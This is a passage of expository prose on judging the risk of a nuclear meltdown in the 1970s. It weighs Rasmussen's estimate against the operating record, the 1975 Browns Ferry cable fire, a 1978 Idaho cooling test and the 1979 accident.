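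American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then without a meltdown. This record, which supporters of nuclear power often cited, was almost worthless as a test of Rasmussen's estimate. The chance of no meltdown was 97.5% if he was right and 78% if the true rate was ten times as high, a likelihood ratio of only 1.25 in his favour. An outsider could learn more from a near miss. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to some cables while using a candle to look for air leaks, and the fire disabled many of the plant's safety systems at once.

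Independent tests gave some support to the engineers. In December 1978, researchers in Idaho simulated a broken cooling pipe in a small reactor built for the purpose. A failure could have embarrassed the industry, but the emergency cooling worked better than the researchers' computer models had predicted. However, the test simulated a large pipe break, so it provided little evidence about fires, small leaks or confused operators.

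The five steps would have led the outsider to conclude that a meltdown was probably several times as likely as Rasmussen had said, with a wide margin of error in both directions. The outsider would also have expected a meltdown to start, most likely, with something that disabled several safeguards at once. The later record is consistent with both conclusions. The accident in March 1979 adds less support than its timing suggests, because with about 70 American reactors running, even a rate of 1 in 1,000 per reactor per year gave only about a 1% chance of a meltdown within two months.
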